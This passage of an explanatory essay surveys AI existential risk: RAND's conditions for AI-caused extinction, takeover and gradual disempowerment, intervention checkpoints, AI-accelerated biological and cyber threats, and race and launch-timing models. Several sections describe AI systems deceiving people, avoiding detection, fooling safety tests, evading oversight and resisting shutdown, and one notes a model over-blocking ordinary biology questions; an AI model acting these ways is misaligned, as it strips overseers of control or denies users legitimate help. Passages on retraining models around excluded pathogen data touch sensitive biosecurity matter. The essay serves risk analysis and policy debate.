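RAND did not think ordinary climate change would kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but could not say clearly what AI would contribute to it.

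The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most dangerous gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Most of these would also help against threats unrelated to AI.

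The study is useful because it forces people who predict extinction to explain how the last survivors would die. But its first condition, the aim of causing extinction, applies to the three routes it examined and not to every route. Minsky's machine, for example, wouldn't have that aim. RAND's findings are therefore compatible with the October analysis's claim that an AI catastrophe doesn't require hostility. The findings show that a war or pandemic is unlikely to wipe out humanity by accident, but not that people could survive a century of industrial expansion by machines that ignored them.

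The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that nothing would limit a superintelligence to three methods people already know. That is true, but nobody can assess an unknown weapon, and one reader of the post reasonably asked for a concrete example. The group's better objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill most of a population. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system could likewise take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

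The Rotterdam example understates the force a takeover would need, since the Dutch army had already been fighting an invasion for four days. It also makes recovery look easier than it would be. Allied armies arrived from outside and freed the Netherlands within five years, but humanity would have no such allies. A system that already ruled the world would also find RAND's conditions easier to meet, because it would control the physical systems and have much less need to hide. Human survival would then depend mostly on the system's goals and whether it still needed people.

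### Losing control slowly

A takeover could happen gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes permanent collapse. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses.

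Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can absorb a shock of size 100 and that such harms reduce that capacity by 10 every year. A financial crisis of size 40 would do no lasting damage in the first year. In the eighth year, when the society can absorb only 30, the same crisis would bring it down. People might blame the crisis, although the society could have survived it in the first year.

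This better explains how a collapse might start than why nobody would recover. Societies have rebuilt after wars, famines and the fall of governments. A collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if something also prevented rebuilding, such as a lasting AI-run dictatorship or damage to the conditions people need to live.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that requires neither a collapse nor an AI system that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers,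 so even dictators need some cooperation. Ideologies need people to hold them, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear.

If AI systems did the work, fought the wars and produced most of the culture, people could keep their votes but lose this leverage. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, because owners who insisted on employing people would lose business to those who didn't.

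Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People are twice as rich, but four-fifths of the economy serves purposes they didn't choose. This is relative disempowerment, and it could look like a boom. If AI-run companies also drove up the price of land and energy tenfold, people could buy only a fifth as much land and energy as before, despite having twice the money. If prices kept rising until people could no longer afford food, they would be absolutely disempowered and might die out.

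The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that people who lose economic leverage will lose political power too. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and in many democracies governments look after them well. Norway gets a great deal of money from oil and has remained democratic. Neither case fully tests the assumption, because most workers expect to become pensioners one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army. No state has ever been able to do without its people's labour, so there is no precedent for how a state would treat people whose work it didn't need.

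### Would people intervene in time?

A slow decline seems easier to stop than a sudden takeover, because people have more chances to notice it and change course. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the general form of this idea the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and counts it among the three most popular arguments against existential risk.

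Extra checkpoints help less when a single cause could make people fail at all of them. If there are ten checkpoints and people have an independent 30% chance of stopping the process at each, the chance that they fail at all ten is under 3%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the companies and governments able to intervene will never do so because they profit too much from AI. The chance of failing at every checkpoint is then about 22%, and adding more checkpoints can't reduce it below 20%.

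Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this sort of common cause. A government might try to protect people's jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend their money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Each success would make them richer and make the next attempt at regulation harder. Delay would also make intervention harder, because fewer people train for a profession once they expect AI to take it over. A country that waited twenty years might no longer have enough doctors or engineers to go back to relying on people.

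The warning signs may also be unclear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex, closely connected system combine into a disaster even though each part seems to be working. Checking the parts one at a time could therefore miss the danger.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like these treat people as too passive. He points out that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude. What people believe about AI can also change events before AI does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests that public attention can shift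 quickly.

This is a serious objection to the idea that decline would continue smoothly, but it doesn't show that people would stop the decline. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI might cause some of the most serious disruption. Angry voters could force a government to regulate AI carefully, or they could start a conflict in which every side adopted more AI to win.

Sudden takeovers have checkpoints too, because a system has to acquire dangerous abilities before it can use them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Companies can test for these abilities while people are still in charge, but they would have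 to test early and often enough to notice a system learning to fool the tests before it became good at it.

A gradual loss of control therefore gives people more chances to intervene, but safety depends more on whether anyone with the power to intervene would want to, and whether warnings would come while changing course was still practical.

### Is disempowerment always bad?

AI systems can become more powerful without making people less so. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes AI empowerment from human disempowerment and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. For example, an AI system that discovered a cure for malaria would gain influence over medicine while giving millions of patients more years to pursue their own plans. But people and an AI system can't both have the final say when they disagree about a decision, such as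 whether to dam a river.

Even losing the final say might not seem terrible, since most people today have almost no influence over world affairs, and many would be better off under a ruler that ended war and disease and otherwise left them alone. Cappelen and colleagues would count life under such a ruler as survival. But Kulveit and colleagues think people would lose an enormous part of their potential if they could no longer direct resources towards their own ends, even if living standards never fell below today's. People would also have no remedy if the ruler changed its mind.

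Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe depends on how much expected value an event destroys, so losing control to a benevolent AI system would not count as one. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of a good future if it stays in charge. Handing power to an AI system would be an improvement if it raised that chance to 80%, but an existential catastrophe if it lowered it to 5%. But anyone who could establish in advance that a system offered the 80% chance would have solved most of the alignment problem. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that take power in ways nobody intended, which makes them unlikely to rule benevolently.

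Some people would even accept the end of humanity if machines carried on something worthwhile. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. Parents don't usually think it tragic that their children will outlive them and want different things. If machines had friendships, made discoveries and enjoyed their lives, their future could contain a great deal of value without any humans in it.

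The machines that replaced us might not be worthy successors. If they felt nothing, nobody would enjoy what they built, and if they wanted only paperclips, they would be poor successors even if they were conscious. The comparison with children also leaves out that the machines might kill us. Even good successors would not make it acceptable to kill 8 billion people, and they could presumably flourish without doing so, since the solar system has room for them and us. People who hope for worthy successors also have a reason to keep control for now, because they could hand over power later if the machines deserved it, but they might never be able to take it back.

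## How AI may bring other catastrophic risks sooner

Even if people keep every AI system under control, someone's use of one could still cause a catastrophe. AI can speed up research, so that people discover dangerous technologies sooner. It can also reduce the skill and money needed to use those technologies, and leave everyone else less time to prepare a defence.

Lack of skill has limited the harm done by groups that want to kill many people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites a historian who wrote that police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen thinks most such groups have been even less competent, and fears that superintelligent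 AI would supply the competence they lack. Such help may not cost much. He reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available AI model so that it gave far more help with pandemic pathogens.

### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. They haven't drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

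Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a harmful technology that does not destroy civilization, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could close every physics department and confiscate every battery, but the secret would leak and some people would hide what they needed. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

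The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world like the present one, where:

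- governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the worst crimes
- countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate
- people have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatened human survival.

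Besides a cheap weapon, a black ball could be a military technology that gave powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or an experiment that everyone wrongly believed to be safe. It could also be a profitable activity that did a little damage each time but ruined the world once billions of people took it up. AI's effect on skill and cost matters most for cheap weapons, whose danger depends on how destructive they are as well as how easy they are to make. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

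Persuading half of all potential attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk by much less than half. Suppose that 10,000 people would use a certain weapon, and that devastating civilisation takes between one and 10,000 attackers, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if it takes more than 5,000 of them, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10%.

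Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger global governance and policing that can prevent almost any attack. In one illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* denies that worldwide surveillance would help even if the hypothesis is true. At the least, such surveillance would create the danger that a government becomes a dictatorship nobody could remove, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.

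Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, we can't infer from it when someone will draw the black ball. AI could make that happen sooner by greatly speeding up the invention of new technologies.

### A century in a decade

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

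An AI-driven speedup would be uneven, because people would still think, argue and hold elections at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast depends on how quickly AI's research effort could grow. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's contribution grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year efficiency improves about tenfold and companies run their models on 2.5 times as much computing power. So once AI does as much research as people do, the total would grow far faster than it does now.

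MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century's progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, roughly doubling each year, given diminishing returns to research. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort. That is about ten million-fold growth in a decade, a thousand times the higher requirement.

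The allowance for experiments is little more than a guess, and its accuracy varies by field. Suppose a mathematical project and a vaccine project would each take people ten years. Thinking takes up 95% of the time in the mathematical project but only 30% in the vaccine project, where the rest goes on experiments and trials. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the mathematical project takes about seven months, but the vaccine project still takes about seven years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics least.

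Recent results fit this pattern. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken an enormous amount of work to determine in the laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that about 2,000 AI agents had analysed data on roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The agents used data from earlier experiments, so their speed is little evidence of how fast anyone could have collected it.

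MacAskill and Moorhouse answer worries about slow fields by noting that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could provide a century's worth even if medicine stood still. This defends their forecast well, but average progress is a poor measure of the danger, which depends on particular fields. Ten years' progress in virology could be disastrous if protective measures advanced by only two years' worth, while a century's progress in mathematics might be harmless.

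### When speed raises the total risk

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on defence. Ten dangerous technologies lie ahead. Each carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year from its discovery until people have a defence against it, and each defence takes five years to build. One technology left undefended for one year counts as one technology-year of exposure. After N technology-years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

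1 − 0.999^N

If the technologies arrive one per decade, people finish the defence against each one before the next appears. The total exposure is 10 × 5 = 50 technology-years, which gives a 4.9% chance of catastrophe.

If the technologies instead arrive one a year, but people can still build only one defence at a time, each is undefended for longer than the one before. The first is undefended for five years. The second arrives a year later, but its defence isn't ready until year ten, so it is undefended for nine years. The third is undefended for 13 years and the tenth for 41. The total is 230 technology-years, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 21%. If people could build all the defences in parallel, each technology would again be undefended for only five years, and the total would return to 50.

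| Arrival of technologies | How people build defences | Chance of catastrophe in the first 15 years | Total exposure | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | Each before the next arrives | 1.0% | 50 | 4.9% |
| One a year | Side by side | 4.9% | 50 | 4.9% |
| One a year | One at a time | 8.6% | 230 | 20.6% |

Speed alone therefore brings risk forward. It raises the total only when defence cannot keep up, and defence can keep up without speeding up as much as discovery. If one technology arrives every year and defences are built one at a time, the total exposure is still 50 when each defence takes about 21 months instead of five years. Defence is then only about three times faster, while discovery is ten times faster.

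The model leaves out that AI could reduce the skill and money needed to use each technology, which could make it more dangerous by letting more people use it. If the yearly chance of catastrophe doubled to 0.2%, the totals would rise from 4.9% to 9.5% and from 21% to 37%. Cheaper weapons would therefore increase the total risk even if defenders kept up.

It also assumes that a defence is always possible. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when people discover a dangerous technology and closes when they can prevent unacceptable damage from it, but he warns that some might never close. If a technology with no defence arrived 90 years early, it would add 90 technology-years of exposure. That would mean an extra 8.6% chance of catastrophe, provided nothing else had gone wrong.

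MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similarly limited claim. They think very fast progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they don't argue that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate.

### The case of mirror bacteria

Scientists noticed the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of an ordinary one with all its molecules reversed. Nielsen reports that some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise such an organism, and that it could therefore spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. The evidence is theoretical, since releasing one to test this would be unsafe.

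The research that led in this direction was not malicious. Some scientists were pursuing basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that individual mirror molecules could make more stable medicines. Many of the scientists involved then published a joint warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned their work on mirror life.

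This is encouraging because it shows that people can sometimes recognise a possible black ball before they draw it. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones, and here the researchers chose to delay. But they had time to discuss the danger, and few other people had the skills to continue the work without them. If the warning came 20 years before anyone could build a mirror bacterium, research at ten times the speed would cut that to two years. If AI gave thousands of other people the same skills, a promise to stop by the original experts would no longer offer much protection.

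### What AI adds to biological risk today

The largest laboratory test of whether AI helps beginners with biology found no significant benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

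With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

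The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It was also easier than a real attempt in one important way, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain dangerous materials. But it can't show how much newer models would help beginners.

AI helps much more when the work happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

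The gap is commonly attributed to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the laboratory trial's records and found that the models had also often given wrong advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to lack the practical skill for assembly. But the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the practical step may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

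The true figure could be below 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that lack of practical skill will keep beginners out. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, so their opinion is informed, but it is no substitute for a trial with current models.

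AI companies run their own tests, though these can be hard to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study of whether the company's Beam model gave a beginner more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The study involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. Its comparison also measures only how much danger one more model adds. If every new model gave 10% more help than the last, each release would look nearly harmless, but ten releases would multiply the help by 2.6.

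Anthropic's own assessment is more worrying. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 the company said Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that a malicious person could use the same abilities in developing a biological weapon. Anthropic has little to gain from advertising that its product could help a terrorist, though a company may exaggerate its product's abilities. Anthropic at first blocked so many biology questions that this hindered ordinary research. An update in August cut the mistaken blocks by about 85%, and in September the company gave vetted scientists more access.

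Experts with AI may be more dangerous than beginners with AI. Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. The attempts that Anthropic reported in September came from researchers, who in one of the five cases were apparently planning experiments to help a bird flu virus adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so it's impossible to tell from the request alone whether anyone meant harm.

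AI has also begun to design simple biological systems. Researchers used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. According to the review by Chan and colleagues, no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then tested it. A virus would need several further properties to cause a pandemic, including the ability to spread between people and evade their immune systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

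### Attacks on computers

Computer attacks don't require a laboratory, so AI can both plan them and carry them out. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems, but this didn't show that AI could disable a country's electricity supply or hospitals.

The same skill helps defenders, who can search their own software for flaws and fix them before anyone else looks. But getting the fixes installed is difficult. If AI finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 hospitals use, the developer might fix it within a day, while the last hospital takes six months to install the fix. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. AI-written fixes would do little for that hospital unless they also reached it sooner.

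### Physical bottlenecks and slow adoption

AI is starting to reduce the physical obstacles to making a weapon. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an AI model. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to replace some experiments with simulations, plan the rest much more carefully, and eventually run them with robots. But someone must still buy, supply and maintain the robots, which a small group might find hard to do in secret.

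Physical obstacles also slow defence. A vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it protects anyone, while an attacker needs neither permission nor a safe product. Slow progress for everyone gives people more time, but defenders may be worse off if design becomes fast while production stays slow.

Slow adoption of AI would make an economic upheaval less likely, but it would do little to stop a group that wanted to use AI in an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI in risky settings, and they may be right about hospitals, factories and governments. But an attack may need just one group willing to try, and a defence often works only when thousands of organisations adopt it.

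### Whether defence can keep up

People usually let innovation proceed and deal with problems as they appear. Nielsen considers this the best reply to people who fear dangerous technologies, and he expects it to work well in the short term. Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer, for example, after scientists discovered the damage. He doubts that the approach would work for a sudden jump in technology, such as the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, one of President Truman's most senior military advisers, told Truman that the bomb would never go off. Waiting for a problem to appear is also much riskier when the first instance of it could spread around the world by itself.

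AI could also speed up defence, and governments and companies have begun to fund this. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to help develop vaccines and medicines, and work to stop people from using AI to build biological weapons. OpenAI separately sponsors developers of pandemic preparedness tools.

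Another approach is to stop people from physically making dangerous designs. The heads of several AI companies have urged the US government to require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The US has also introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Such checks can stop many people at a step they can't easily avoid. However, the checks have often worked by comparing orders with known threats, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI could design sequences that look different but do the same harm.

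Restrictions on the AI models themselves have proved easier to undo. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later retrained it on 110 of them. The retrained model gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. This suggests that leaving out data slows people down but doesn't stop anyone who has that data and can retrain the model.

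Defences that work against many pathogens avoid some of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that detect new diseases early. People can build these without knowing which pathogen is coming. If the ten technologies in the model were all pathogens, arriving one a year, and a single five-year programme begun when the first appeared could stop them all, the total exposure would be 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 technology-years. The chance of catastrophe would be 1.5%, compared with 21% if people built a separate defence against each in turn. Real lamps and masks would not stop every pathogen, but people could start producing them before the first one appeared.

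In other areas, attackers may keep the advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that building a swarm of small drones is currently much cheaper than protecting people from one. Defences can even make war more likely. A nuclear-armed country with an effective missile shield could attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival that saw the shield being built might feel pressure to strike before it was finished.

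## How the two dangers affect each other

A country that fears what a rival would do with superintelligence may try to build its own first and spend less time making it safe. That would make people more likely to lose control of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning behind such a race before arguing against it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as agents at least as good as the best people in every field. The reasoning is that anyone who alone controlled such agents might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

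The table gives the value of each outcome, first for country A and then for country B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| A races | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if neither had raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that it leaves out the danger a race creates for its winner. Their numbers only rank the outcomes, but treating them as amounts shows why the omission matters. Suppose that a race, even by one country alone, brings a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing against a country that holds back is then worth 70% of 4, or 2.8, which is less than the 3 each country gets if both hold back. Against a country that races, racing is still better, because it is worth 1.4 and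 holding back is worth 0. Each country now has a reason to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so treaties and inspections become very valuable. If the chance of catastrophe were only 5%, racing would still be the better choice whatever the other country did. The governments most tempted to race are therefore those that think a loss of control is unlikely.

A race to build superintelligence could also start a war between countries, possibly a nuclear one, before anyone has built it. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon has a reason to attack before that happens.

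Dangerous technologies can in turn make a loss of control worse. A system that had escaped human control could use any weapon people had already made, or any automated laboratory able to make one. Attacks by people could also help it indirectly. During an engineered pandemic, a government would have fewer officials to monitor AI systems, and might hand more decisions to AI because so many of its staff were ill.

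### How much the risks overlap

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (9/10 × 29/30), or 13%. If a pandemic catastrophe happens only in futures where AI also causes one, the chance is 10%. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements from before ChatGPT existed, and the difference of three percentage points is small compared with their uncertainty.

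The overlap matters more for deciding what to do. Suppose people found a way to stop all engineered pandemics. If the risks are independent, the total risk falls from 13% to 10%. If the pandemics in Ord's estimate were all caused by misaligned AI systems that had no other way to win, the total falls from 10% to 6.7%. If those systems could use another weapon, it stays at 10%. Biological defences are worth having in any case, but how much they protect people from a hostile superintelligence depends on how else it could attack.

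### Which should come first?

A superintelligence that people controlled might protect them from most other threats. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that it could help countries avoid war, counter new biological weapons and advise leaders on the likely consequences of their decisions. People therefore have to weigh the protection they might gain from having superintelligence soon against the danger of building it badly, which is a reason to wait.

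Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates two kinds of risk that pull in these opposite directions. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could hit. A step risk, such as the risk of jumping a crevasse, comes from passing through a transition, and taking longer over it doesn't generally increase the risk. The launch of a superintelligence is perhaps the clearest step risk that humanity faces.

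In the book, Bostrom preferred superintelligence to arrive before other very dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule). A superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do much less to make superintelligence safe. Suppose developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and developing nanotechnology carries a 5% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, for a total of 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 10%. The order would matter less if people used the extra time before superintelligence to make it safer. Developing nanotechnology first would be better if the delay cut the risk from superintelligence to below about 5.3%.

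Someone can want superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology without wanting it to arrive soon. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, he thought the risks that build up over time before AI arrives (state risks) were low compared with the risk from the transition to AI itself (step risk). This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

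### When a year's delay pays

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) expresses this trade-off as a formula. It assumes that a successful AGI launch would end all other existential risks. Humanity's chance of survival is then the chance of surviving those risks until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well.

Suppose the step risk of launching superintelligence is 10% and other existential risks add up to 0.2% a year. Launching now gives a 90% chance of success. Launching in a year gives a chance of 99.8% × (1 − the new step risk), which is also 90% if the step risk has fallen to about 9.82%. A year's delay therefore raises the chance of success only if it cuts the step risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points.

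This is a low bar if safety research is making progress. If research cut the step risk by a tenth every year, the first year would remove one percentage point. Delay would keep improving the odds for about 16 years, until the step risk was just under 2%, and would raise the overall chance of success from 90% to 95%. Ord put the total existential risk over the century at 1 in 6, which leaves roughly 0.08% a year for everything except AI if the risks are independent. The required cut would then be even smaller, at 0.07 points. But a year of delay that didn't reduce the step risk would still slightly lower the overall chance of success.

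AI can also change the state risk. Suppose so many people learned from AI models how to make pathogens that other existential risks rose to 1% a year. Each year's delay would then have to cut the step risk by 0.91 percentage points instead of 0.18. Whether this is a reason to hurry depends on what people delay. The state risk keeps rising if they hold back only superintelligence while ever more capable models reach the public, but it may not if they hold back those models too.

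The rule's answer depends on what a person cares about. If the state risk is h a year and research reduces the step risk at a steady rate s, the best time to launch is when the step risk has fallen to h/(h + s). The table applies this formula to a step risk that falls by a tenth every year.

| What the decision-maker wants to avoid | State risk per year | Launch once the step risk is below |
|---|---|---|
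| Human extinction, at a rate Binder uses | 0.1% | 1% |
| Human extinction, at the rate in the example | 0.2% | 2% |
| The destruction of one threatened country | 1% | 9% |
| The deaths of people alive today, from any cause | 2.5% | 19% |

A government afraid of a nuclear attack would therefore launch at a much higher risk than humanity as a whole should accept. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire for this reason. If a technique cut the step risk from 12% to 8%, the government in the table would launch at once. Publishing would be worse than secrecy only if the government would otherwise have waited, or others would have restrained it, until the risk was below 8%.

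### Bostrom's case for speed

The last row of the table is close to Bostrom's position in his 2026 paper, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, average life expectancy rises when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

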